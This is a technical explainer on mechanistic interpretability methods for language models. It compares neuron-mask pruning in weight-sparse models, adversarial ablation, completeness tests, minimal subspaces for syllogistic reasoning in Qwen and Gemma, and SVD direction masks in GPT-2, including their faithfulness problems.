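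The loss here is measured against the correct answer, so it doesn't penalise a circuit for doing the task better than the model does, or in a different way. Node pruning in GPT-2 instead aimed to reproduce the model's own output distribution.

Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the non-zero weights that connect two retained nodes, and reported the geometric mean over the tasks. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss, and pruned both in the same way. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges.

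Counting edges favours the sparse model. In a dense model, 10 retained channels feeding 10 retained neurons form 100 edges, while in a sparse model 15 edges might connect the same 20 nodes. Part of the ratio could therefore appear even if both masks kept equally many nodes, but edge counting probably doesn't explain all of it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of its three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

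### Closing a string with the right quote

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The input is an opening bracket, a single or double quote, and the text of the string, and the model must output the matching quote and a closing bracket. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active at an opening quote of either kind. It is a quote detector. A second neuron is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one, so its sign gives the type.
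2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token has the same positive value whatever the text, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type forward. A positive value favours the double closing quote and a negative value the single one.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the pretraining data.

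This is one of three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand, all chosen because they seemed simple. A second circuit, which determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, is messier. Its short description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, and to produce that description the researchers removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate.

The description led to a prediction about the unpruned model. One head measures nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, so the signal should weaken as a list grows longer. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low task loss because it comes from testing the whole network on inputs outside the set used for pruning.

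### Alignment determines the size of a mask

In the two-neuron example with activations a + b and a − b, a mask had to keep both neurons to preserve a, while a subspace needed only one direction. Weight sparsity pushes a model towards giving a its own neuron, which makes the mask as small as the subspace. The number of nodes in a mask therefore depends both on how much information the task needs and on whether training aligned the computation with the nodes.

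In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate each model's activations into the other's. The map from sparse to dense is linear, so changing one channel of the sparse model corresponds to moving the dense model's activation along one direction. They shifted the channel that holds the quote type from "double" towards "single". When they applied the corresponding shift to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar shift on another task had a weaker effect.

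A quantity that occupies one node in the sparse model can be a single direction in the dense one. A rank-1 subspace could capture it in both, while a mask might need many channels of the dense model. The experiment doesn't establish how many. The researchers had also trained the sparse model partly so that exchanges between the two models would work.

Two other results suggest limits to the benefits of sparse training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes a vision transformer in which pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation. Its sparsest version had lost 90% of its weights, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the two findings may be compatible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders,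 which re-express activations as sums of a few learned directions. Sparse training may therefore matter less for MLP neurons than for residual channels, since the nonlinear function already singles out the neurons' axes.

### Small circuits that compute something else

A small, readable circuit can reach the target loss even if the intact model does the task differently. The LessWrong replication tested for this in weight-sparse models trained on short English stories. The three tasks were matching "he" or "she" to a name, a simplified form of indirect object identification with "him" or "her", and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

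The first test compared two reference values for removed activity, zero and the mean. Zero gave much smaller circuits in nearly every case. For matching a pronoun to a name, the circuit had roughly 10 nodes with zero and 100 with the mean. The remaining tests used zero and revealed four problems.

- **A meaningless task also has a small circuit.** The author asked for "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning found about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% probability.
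- **Attention can disappear.** In the intact model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pronoun circuit the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the values that pruning kept are large only at names.
- **Nodes can change their meaning.** One node responds to male names in the intact model and to female names in the pruned one.
- **The circuit can fail where the model succeeds.** In the training prompts for the second task, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore find the first person's gender directly, or take the opposite of the second person's. The intact model gave the right pronoun 81% probability when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. The author pruned it 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits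 gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

Normalisation is part of the explanation. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block and before the output. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a contribution that was minor in the intact model can determine the answer. *Sparse but Not Simpler* describes the same effect. In the replication, fixing the scaling at its values from the intact run made circuits with the same loss much larger. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this correction alone isn't enough.

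The tests are a serious objection to the pruning method, but they are less direct evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits, which set masked neurons to their mean activations. The replication's author acknowledges that using means might have given more faithful results, and says the findings concern how to extract circuits, not whether sparse training is a good idea.

Gao and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing activations out of their normal range should usually harm performance. That is plausible for an arbitrary ablation, but pruning searches an enormous number of combinations for ones that improve performance, so the rare exceptions matter. The meaningless task shows how far such a search can go, at least when ablated activations are set to zero.

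The researchers also explain why they did not use counterfactual values. In the task with ".add" and "+=", both prompts of a pair contain the same variable name, so exchanging activity between them leaves the name unchanged. The test would not detect that a circuit lacked the parts that copy the name. Mean ablation would, because it removes the information about the name. The researchers also tried a stricter test, replacing removed activity with values drawn from other inputs, and found it much harder to satisfy. They don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful.

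In the discussion below the replication, a researcher who works on decomposing model weights reported similar failures and attributed them to cancellation. In a large network, one can choose parts that matter individually but whose effects cancel when all of them are removed together. The researcher suggested removing random or deliberately damaging subsets instead.

### Removing the rest in every combination

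Suppose two parts outside a circuit affect the correct answer's logit, one adding 5 and the other subtracting 5. If a fraction p of the first and q of the second remains, their joint effect is

5p − 5q

The two parts add nothing to the logit when both are intact (p = q = 1) or both are fully ablated (p = q = 0), so a test that removes them together finds them irrelevant. But removing only the first (p = 0, q = 1) lowers the logit by 5. An adversarial partial ablation searches for such combinations. It leaves the selected parts intact and chooses how much of every other part to keep so that the output is as wrong as possible.

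In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that learned masks over a network's own units are very unlikely to survive this, but they don't test any such mask. They instead split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into about 10,000 active rank-1 matrices, then searched for the ones behind particular predictions.

After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary pruning search kept six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. When an adversary could choose how much of the other pieces to keep, the probability dropped below 0.0005. Pruning with random partial ablations kept 14 pieces, which failed just as badly against the adversary. When the pruning search included the adversary, it kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

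These figures show that an ordinary search can select a tiny set of parts and miss others that affect the result, but not how often this happens with neuron masks. The six pieces had to work at one position in one prompt, whereas each of Gao and colleagues' masks has to work on many prompts and at every position, which makes accidental cancellation less likely.

It is also unclear how much robustness to require. On ordinary text, the KL divergence between the intact model and Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 25 after 160. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can combine tiny effects from circuits that are practically inactive, but they have no firm rule for where to stop.

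### Enough to give the answer, but not needed for it

A circuit can pass a retention test but fail a simple ablation test, even without an adversary. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives many examples from a five-layer model trained on children's stories. The model has dense weights and sparse activations. At each token, only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP pass on their output.

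The researchers built a separate circuit for each of 16 prompts by adding the neurons with the largest effects and setting all other MLP neurons to zero. They define two ratios:

F = P(circuit only) / P(intact model)

C = P(circuit removed) / P(intact model)

P is the probability of the word that the intact model predicts. F measures faithfulness. C, called completeness, measures how much of the answer remains without the circuit. Ideally, F is 1 and C is 0.

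Within a limit of 50 neurons, 15 of the 16 circuits reached an F of 0.95, with a median of 12 neurons. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, but at most 40 are active at any token, so at most 400 are active in a ten-token prompt. Setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing, so a circuit of 12 is less remarkable than the total suggests. The circuits also keep the attention heads, which the 12 doesn't include. As a control, removing 11 random neurons left the prediction almost unchanged, but most random sets of 11 would have contained only inactive neurons.

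The values of C vary far more than those of F:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for F ≥ 0.95 | C at that size | Neurons needed for C ≤ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 | more than 50 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.606 | 37 |
| eat | 11 | 0.198 | 11 |
| cry | 15 | 0.009 | 3 |

For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to give "mirror" 96% of its original probability. Without them, the model still gives the word 90% of its original probability, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to redundant pathways.

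Both ratios can be high for the same group of neurons. Suppose two groups each add 4 to the logit gap between the right word and its only rival. With both groups, the gap is 8 and the right word has a probability of 0.9997. With either group alone, the gap is 4 and the probability is 0.982. Retaining only the first group gives an F of 0.98, and removing it gives a C of 0.98, so by these ratios the group is sufficient and almost entirely unnecessary. Removing it halves the logit gap, but the probability falls by less than 0.02.

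Components can also be necessary but not sufficient. In the string-closing circuit, the quote detector alone can't give the answer because it doesn't carry the type of quote, but the head needs the detector to find the opening quote. For "cry", removing 3 neurons destroys the prediction, but reproducing it takes 15.

Gao and colleagues checked both properties. Removing their circuits from the otherwise intact sparse models severely damaged task performance, so the rest of the model can't fully replace those circuits. This check can't rule out the replication's other findings, because a node can be essential to the intact model and still function differently after pruning.

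## The smallest subspace that preserves logical inference

Kean and Boix-Adsera tested subspaces of the residual stream by both retention and ablation, and their results are much clearer than those for the neuron circuits of single prompts. In each of two language models, one or two directions were enough for the model to judge whether a short argument is valid. Removing those directions reduced the models to guessing on such arguments but had little effect on most other tasks.

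Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret this as evidence of a "core machinery for logic", comparable to a network for formal reasoning that Kean and others have reported in the human brain. They see it as part of a wider pattern that includes neurons specialised for one cognitive domain. The experiments show that the models' later layers depend on these directions, but not whether the inference takes place in these directions or they only carry a result computed in earlier layers.

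### Searching for the best k directions

The search for a minimal viable subspace (MVS) works on one layer and one rank k at a time. It applies the retention formula, h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), to that layer's residual stream at every prompt token, then runs the remaining layers as usual. After this projection, the residual stream at each token can vary between prompts along only k dimensions.

The search adjusts U, whose k orthonormal columns span the subspace, to minimise

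L(U) = average over prompts x of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_U(· | x) )

Here p is the intact model's distribution over the next token at the end of the prompt, and p_U is the same distribution under retention. The loss does not include predictions at earlier positions. It also does not require labeled answers, because the target is the intact model's own prediction, even when that is wrong. Kean and Boix-Adsera contrast this with DAS, which requires the researcher to name a causal variable in advance, and say that causal head gating addresses a similar question about attention heads.

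Plain gradient descent would not keep the columns of U orthonormal. If k is 1 and a training step stretches U's only column to length 2, UUᵀ multiplies the retained part of the activation by 4 instead of leaving it unchanged. The search therefore trains an unconstrained matrix V of the same size and computes its QR decomposition, V = UR, at every step. The columns of U are orthonormal and span the same subspace as V's. The search uses U for the projection and discards R, a k × k matrix that holds the lengths and overlaps of V's columns.

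To compare tasks with different difficulty, Kean and Boix-Adsera define

recovery = (accuracy under retention − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A recovery of 1 means the retained subspace preserves all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means accuracy is at chance. The researcher sets a threshold, say 0.95, and the MVS is any fitted subspace of the lowest rank that reaches that threshold on held-out prompts.

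This rank is an upper bound on the true minimum, because gradient descent can miss a smaller subspace that works. For example, if the search reaches the threshold at rank 5 but fails at rank 4, five directions are enough, though a suitable subspace of rank 4 may still exist.

### Ten thousand short arguments

Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted subspaces at 15 depths in each of two models, Qwen3-8B (36 layers and 4,096 residual channels) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers and 3,840 residual channels). Both models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

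In one of their items, the premises are that a desk is pink and that it is pink if it is cool, and the conclusion is that it is cool. The model has to answer 1 if the argument is valid and 2 if it is not. The right answer here is 2, because something else could have made the desk pink. For a rule "if A, then B", the items use four forms of argument:

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
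| Modus ponens | A | B | yes |
| Denying the antecedent | not A | not B | no |
| Affirming the consequent | B | A | no |
| Modus tollens | not B | not A | yes |

Validity depends on both whether the fact concerns A or B and whether it affirms or denies that proposition. Neither feature alone predicts validity. Each of the four forms also has a version with a negated rule ("if A, then not B"), which makes eight conditions. Half of the items with each kind of rule are valid, so a negation in the rule doesn't predict validity either.

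Kean and Boix-Adsera combined the eight conditions with 14 families of sentence templates, 48 sets of content and two vocabularies, one of English words and one of pronounceable nonwords. This gave 10,752 items. They dropped 32 whose noun and verb shared a stem, leaving 10,720.

The search used English words and 11 of the template families. Three test sets of 256 items each then measured how far the result generalises. The first had new content in the same templates, and the second had nonwords in them. The third used the remaining three families, which express the rule as a supposition, as a "whenever" sentence, or as a statement that one set is a subset of another.

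The control tasks cover other abilities. Most of them also require the answer 1 or 2:

- **Word recall:** saying which of two words appeared in a list.
- **Language:** telling an English sentence from a string of nonsense words.
- **Factual knowledge:** answering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with the options cut to two.
- **Stroop:** naming the ink colour of a colour word when the two may conflict.
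- **Matrix completion:** filling the blank in a pattern of digits.
- **PrOntoQA:** deducing whether a named individual belongs to an invented category.

The model answers with the label A or B when finding the odd digit out of three, but multiplication requires the number itself. Another test has the model continue a Wikipedia passage and measures the KL divergence per token from the intact model. Matrix completion can't be used to draw conclusions about Qwen, because the intact model scored 54% on it, barely better than chance.

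### Two directions in Qwen, one in Gemma

In both models, the rank needed to preserve logical inference falls with depth, reaching two in the middle layers. Kean and Boix-Adsera based their main results on a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma. The accuracies below are averages over the two models.

| Test | Intact | Subspace ablated | Only subspace retained |
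|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms, three test sets | 0.99, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.96, 0.96 |
| Factual knowledge, working memory, cognitive control, arithmetic | well above chance | unchanged | at or below chance |
| Continuing a text | KL of 0 | KL close to 0 | KL much higher |

(Scores can drop below chance because any reply outside the permitted labels counts as wrong.)

The ablation used the directions that the retention search found, without further training. In the sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, small sets of neurons often reproduced a prediction that the model could also make without them. The transfer to new templates and nonwords is good evidence against overfitting, which is a risk when a search can adjust 8,192 numbers.

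Removing just two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen destroys performance on logic. This result is informative because removing any two dimensions should leave most tasks intact. The failure of the controls under retention is less informative. Retention removes the other 4,094 dimensions at every token, so any task should fail unless its answer already lies in the remaining two.

Kean and Boix-Adsera don't report a control with random subspaces. Jiang (2026) ran one on two small pretrained models in *Refit the Probe*. Deleting a subspace that encoded the task's key variable reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 in one model and 0.89 in the other, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 0.03. A random control for MVS would therefore probably confirm that the drop in logic is specific to the chosen directions, and also show that a deletion can easily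 leave the other tasks unharmed.

A stronger test of specialisation is to fit a subspace for each of two tasks and ablate each in turn. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Ablating a network's motion subspace left its classification accuracy at 0.51 for motion and 0.84 for colour, while ablating its colour subspace left accuracy at 0.85 for motion and 0.56 for colour. Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted subspaces only for logic, and suggest mapping other tasks in the same way as future work.

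### PrOntoQA suffers either way

PrOntoQA was the only control that both interventions affected. It is also the control most similar to the syllogisms. A typical item contains several rules, such as "all blints are snicks", along with the fact that Hannah is a blint and the question of whether Hannah is a snick. Items can require up to three such inferences.

The researchers rebuilt this control because, in an earlier version, every question with the answer "false" named a category that didn't appear in the premises, so a model could get every item right by checking whether the category appeared there. Qwen scored 0.998 on that version and 0.736 on the corrected one. Its accuracy can fall by only 0.236 before it reaches chance, compared with 0.489 for Gemma. If both models dropped to 0.62, Gemma would have a recovery of about 0.25 and Qwen of about 0.51, so the raw scores are not comparable.

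Kean and Boix-Adsera don't explain the result. The damage from ablation suggests that the subspace helps with deduction beyond the format of the training items, which supports their claim to have found something general. But the subspace is not sufficient for deduction in general, since retaining only the subspace also does damage. One possible reason is that longer deductions are unfinished at the chosen layers, so the later layers need facts that lie outside the subspace.

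### When the subspace carries the answer format

Many of the tasks use the digits 1 and 2, so the logic subspace might only control which of the two the model outputs. To check, Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models the same two-option MMLU questions, once with the options labeled 1 and 2 and once with A and B. The intact models did about equally well with both. Qwen scored 0.805 with digits and 0.799 with letters, and Gemma scored 0.851 and 0.857.

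Ablating the logic subspace at the last layer tested in Qwen reduced accuracy on the digit version of MMLU to 0% and left the letter version unaffected. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%, so the model was probably no longer producing a permitted digit. At this depth, the logic subspace is an output channel for 1 and 2. In Gemma, ablation at the last tested layer reduced accuracy on all the formats to some extent. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma's output channel may be more abstract.

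The change appears to be gradual. When only Qwen's rank-2 logic subspace is kept, the model first recovers the ability to tell sentences from nonsense at layer 26, and the ability to recall words at layer 30. At layer 22, the subspace does not yet carry the answers to these tasks, even though they use the same digits.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar order of events for multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-8B and a smaller Llama model. They trained linear probes to predict the winning option from the residual stream, then reassigned the options' letters without reordering their texts. Right after the last option, the predictions of middle-layer probes matched the position of the winning text but not its new letter. At the tokens just before the answer, the predictions of late-layer probes matched the letter. The models seem to select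 an option first and attach the letter to it later.

The MMLU result makes it unlikely that the layer-22 subspace is a general channel for the digits. It could still be a channel that links "valid" to 1 and "invalid" to 2 for this task alone, because every syllogism came with the same instruction. Swapping the two labels in the logic task, or replacing them with letters, would test this.

### The cost of a search, and where it stalls

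Each fit takes 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step and covers one layer, one rank and one random seed. Each additional rank requires 45 fits per model, or 72,000 steps, to cover three seeds at all 15 depths. A node mask can cover all layers in one search, although Gao and colleagues needed 256 pruning runs for each pair of model and task to find good settings.

The results of a fit are also noisy. Near the end of training, the KL divergence on a batch of 16 prompts could differ tenfold between neighbouring steps, so Kean and Boix-Adsera summarised each fit by the median of its last five logged values and averaged these medians over seeds.

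The search's starting point also matters. With a plain random start, the search got stuck at a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, at most layers. This is the divergence when the intact model gives one answer a probability of 100% and the model under retention gives each answer 50%, so a search that stops there hasn't found any information about validity. Starting from random directions among the 2,048 that explain the most variance in the layer's activations usually solved the problem.

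But in Qwen the search still stalled near ln 2 from layer 6 to layer 14, whatever the rank. Kean and Boix-Adsera link this to two residual channels with extremely large values. From layer 6 onwards, one accounts for 99.98% of the variance around μ, and the other is 830 times as large as the median channel. The first token makes up 1.2% of positions but accounts for 56% of the two channels' squared size. In many transformers this token is an attention sink, which receives attention that is not useful elsewhere.

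The remedy is to fix these channels in the subspace from the start and train only the remaining directions, at right angles to them. The fixed channels count towards the rank, so with two of them a rank-k search has k − 2 directions left to train. The effect at layer 6 was large:

| Channels fixed | KL at layer 6 | Equivalent probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.67 | 51% |
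| one | 0.26 | 77% |
| two | 0.0034 | 99.7% |

The last column shows the probability that would give this divergence if the intact model were certain of its answer. Fixing four or eight channels gave no further improvement.

The remedy combines the two families of methods, because the fixed part of such a subspace is a mask over two channels and the rest is learned. It also shows that a failed search is weak evidence about the rank a layer needs. The decline in rank with depth is probably real despite the failures in Qwen, because the same decline appears in Gemma, which has no comparable channel and needed no remedy. In Qwen's later layers, the successful subspaces overlap with the two large channels no more than chance would predict, so a channel with enormous variance can be irrelevant to the task at some depths.

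### A verdict or the reasoning behind it

The projection leaves all the earlier layers unchanged. In Qwen, these layers process the rule, the fact and the conclusion using all 4,096 dimensions of the stream, and only the result passes through the two-dimensional subspace. If the earlier layers have computed whether the argument is valid, the later layers need only one bit to choose between 1 and 2, and a single direction can carry it.

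The choice of layers makes this possibility serious. The linear probes that Kean and Boix-Adsera trained to detect validity became almost perfect at layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma. They note that the subspaces at layers 22 and 21 are close to the depth where validity first becomes readable.

A subspace that holds only the final verdict, valid or invalid, would account for all the main results on syllogisms. Retaining it would preserve accuracy because the verdict would still reach the later layers. Ablating it would replace the verdict with an average value and reduce accuracy to chance. New templates and nonwords would make no difference, since the representation of "valid" can be the same for every argument. The rank would fall with depth because early layers have to carry the premises, while later layers have to carry only the answer.

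The small rank may therefore have little to do with logic. The loss covers only the final prediction, where the model chooses between two digits. Any two-way task that the model has finished at a given layer could have an equally small subspace there. Fitting subspaces for word recall or MMLU would test this. Kean and Boix-Adsera do not discuss this explanation, which is an inference from the design of their experiments.

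*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) supports the general argument. It studies networks in which one module sends messages to another. Suppose the sender has information about who holds each object, the receiver has information about where each person is, and the question is where the football is. The sender might send the holder's name, which the receiver uses to look up the location, or it might send the finished answer. The network is accurate in both cases and fails in both when researchers cut the channel, so they can't distinguish the cases by measuring accuracy or by ablation. Layer 22 is in a similar position to that channel, with the earlier layers as the sender and the later ones as the receiver.

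Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a head or neuron can seem critical because it collects and amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights don't implement the ability in question. They therefore move a component's weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, and measure how much of the internal signal for following instructions appears. They traced the ability to shallow components, and found that heads in the middle layers gather and route those components' signals.

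The evidence that the subspace holds a finished judgment of validity is stronger for Qwen than for Gemma. Validity depends on two features, and no weighted sum of them separates valid forms from invalid ones, so the model needs a nonlinear step to combine them. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's plots of Qwen's two-dimensional subspace at layer 22, a straight line separates valid arguments from invalid ones, so this step has already happened. Gemma's plots show clusters for the different forms of argument, and its chosen layer comes three layers before the probes become almost perfect, so the model may still do some of the inference in later layers.

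The rank also understates how much information the subspace passes, because the projection keeps k numbers for each token. Only the tokens from the argument onwards differ between items. If there are 30 such tokens, a rank-2 subspace passes 60 varying numbers, which later attention heads could combine. Keeping the subspace only at the last token, and setting everything else to its mean, would show whether that token already contains the full verdict.

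### What the controls rule out

The controls address several simpler objections. The results with nonwords show that the effect doesn't depend on the meaning of particular words or on whether a conclusion sounds plausible. The new template families make it unlikely that the subspace responds to a fixed sentence pattern. Ablation hardly changes how the model continues ordinary text, so it doesn't damage the model in general, and the digit version of MMLU shows that it doesn't remove the model's ability to answer 1 or 2.

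However, the subspace might represent a general judgement that a statement is right. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) give reason to suspect this in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They computed one direction for validity, from arguments the model judged valid or invalid, and another for factual truth, from statements it judged true or false. In two larger Qwen models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for two unrelated concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction reversed most judgements of validity, and the validity direction did the same to judgements of truth.

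PrOntoQA is the only one of Kean and Boix-Adsera's controls that requires the model to judge whether a statement is true. On the two-option MMLU questions, the model chooses the better answer, which it could do by comparing the options. Ablation affected performance on PrOntoQA, which could be because the task requires deduction or because it requires a true-or-false judgement. Testing the model on plain factual statements such as "Some dogs are canines" would distinguish between these explanations, since it can judge them without inferring anything from premises.

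The claim that the subspace is necessary also needs care, because Jiang shows that ablating a direction can reduce accuracy without removing the information. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and later layers read only the first copy. Deleting that copy ruins performance, but a new probe can still recover y from the second. In Jiang's experiments, new probes trained after a single direction was ablated recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

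The drop to 0.51 therefore shows that the later layers of Qwen and Gemma use the chosen directions to get information about validity, but the ablated layer may still encode validity in some other way. Training a new validity probe on the ablated activations would settle this and take little compute.

### Tests that could tell them apart

He and Wu distinguish the two possibilities by transplanting a message from another input. In the main input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. When the second input's message replaces the first's, a receiver that ignores messages outputs "room", one that forwards finished answers outputs "kitchen", and one that looks up the name in its own memory outputs "hospital". On four small networks built either to forward answers or to look up names, the test identified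 the mechanism correctly in all 4,096 cases.

Syllogisms allow only two answers, so a similar test would need two transplants. Suppose the main input denies the antecedent, which makes it invalid, and the researcher copies the subspace's contents from another argument into it. If the subspace holds only one of the two features that determine validity, the later layers should combine it with the other feature from the main input. The predictions are:

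| Argument copied from | If the subspace holds the verdict | If it holds whether the fact concerns A or B | If later layers ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Affirming the consequent | invalid | valid | invalid |

In the second row, for example, the copied feature indicates that the fact concerns B, and the fact is still a denial in the main input. This combination is modus tollens, which is valid. Kean and Boix-Adsera report no such test, but they suggest comparing their subspaces with DAS subspaces for known logical variables, which would address the same question.

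Patching layer by layer can also show when a result first appears. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tests whether a Llama model computes answers about weekdays, months and hours at the last token or copies them there. Patching the whole residual stream showed that the number arrives at the last token around layer 15, followed by the day, month or hour, and that the result appears around layer 18. This order suggests that the model computes the answer at the last token.

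Studies of individual components suggest how the earlier steps of logical inference might work. *A Implies B* (2024) identifies attention heads that find the rule a question is about and others that process the facts. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that heads that read facts are in earlier layers than heads that make decisions, such as choosing a premise. A researcher could project the outputs of such heads onto the MVS to see which of them write the verdict. The MLPs are harder to interpret. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses patching to find the stages at which they matter, but can't establish whether they store the truth of a fact, apply a logical rule or combine the results.

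## Masking directions instead of neurons

The search for a rank-2 MVS in Qwen had to adjust 8,192 numbers and often got stuck. The directions it found don't correspond to any named component. A method that takes less compute fixes a rotated set of axes in advance and learns only which ones to keep. This is still a mask, but each entry stands for a direction that mixes many neurons.

Let the columns of Q be these axes, orthonormal directions at one site, and let m hold the mask's entries. The matrix that picks out the selected part is

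P = Q diag(m) Qᵀ

If Q is the identity matrix, this is an ordinary neuron mask. For a vector with d entries, the options are:

| Method | Axes | What training decides | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron mask | the neurons | which axes to keep | d |
| Direction mask | a fixed rotated basis | which axes to keep | at most d |
| Free subspace of rank k | none fixed | the axes themselves | d × k |

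The number of directions a mask needs to keep depends on the choice of basis. In the example with activations a + b and a − b, a basis rotated by 45 degrees contains the direction that carries a, so the mask needs only that direction. With a basis rotated by 20 degrees, it would need both directions, just as the neuron mask needs both neurons. The best free subspace of rank k does at least as well on the training objective as any mask that keeps k directions, but a direction mask is not guaranteed to do as well as a neuron mask.

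### Taking the axes from the weights

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, get their axes from a model's weight matrices by singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u are orthonormal, and so are the vectors v. The singular values σ are non-negative and sorted from largest to smallest. When a row vector x passes through W, piece k multiplies the component of x along uₖ by σₖ and outputs the result along vₖ.

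Each attention head has two such matrices. The QK matrix combines the query and key weights and determines how strongly one token attends to another. Each of its pieces adds σₖ(xᵢ·uₖ)(xⱼ·vₖ) to the attention score from token i to token j. The OV matrix combines the value and output weights and transforms the head's input into the output it adds to the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues also decompose the two matrices of each MLP. They append a constant 1 to every input so that the matrices include the biases.

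For attention heads, this solves a problem that masks over single entries have. Rotating a head's queries and keys by the same matrix R changes every entry but leaves the QK matrix as it was, because

(W_Q R)(W_K R)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The axes used to write an attention head's weight entries are arbitrary, while the singular directions depend on what the head computes. If two singular values are equal, though, the SVD can't determine the axes within the plane they share. The argument for masking directions is weaker for MLPs, because the nonlinear function already gives the neurons natural axes. The directions of an MLP's first matrix also pass through that function together, so their effects on the output don't simply add up.

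### Training the mask

The mask multiplies each singular value by a number mₖ between 0 and 1, and the model's weights stay fixed. The loss is

KL(intact model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ mₖ

The second term is an L1 penalty. Ahmad and colleagues leave a penalty on the number of open entries to future work.

In the OV and MLP matrices, a counterfactual input x′ supplies whatever the mask removes:

output = Σ σₖ [ mₖ(x·uₖ) + (1 − mₖ)(x′·uₖ) ] vₖᵀ

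The QK matrices get no such replacement, so closing an entry there removes its piece of the attention score. The researchers explain that a counterfactual prompt has nearly the same wording and can produce nearly the same score. Replacing the original score with the counterfactual one would change almost nothing, and the penalty would close directions that the head needs. The same mask therefore uses two reference values, so its counts for QK and OV directions are not directly comparable.

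### How many directions survive

Ahmad and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 small for the three tasks that Haider and colleagues used for node pruning. The matrices have about 37,000 directions with non-zero singular values, counting 64 for each QK matrix, 65 for each OV matrix and the full rank of the MLP matrices. The numbers of remaining directions given below are estimates based on this total.

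| Task | Directions kept | Approximate number | KL | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 3,200 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 1,800 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 1,200 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and intact models have the same top token. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70 on IOI and from 0.77 to 0.75 on pronouns.

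The paper also gives sparsity figures of 98.7% to 99.5%, but these include directions whose singular value is zero, which contribute nothing. The percentages in the table count a direction as kept if its entry is above 0.01, so an entry of 0.02 counts as much as an entry of 1.

Pruning changed the top token on two thirds of the Greater-Than prompts, so the paper's claim of "minimal impact on performance" is hard to accept for that task. Many of the new answers may still be valid years, but the paper reports no accuracy for Greater-Than. The direction masks had a far higher KL divergence on this task than Haider and colleagues' earlier node masks, but a much lower one on IOI and pronouns. The two studies used different data and different ways of removing activity, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of mask is better.

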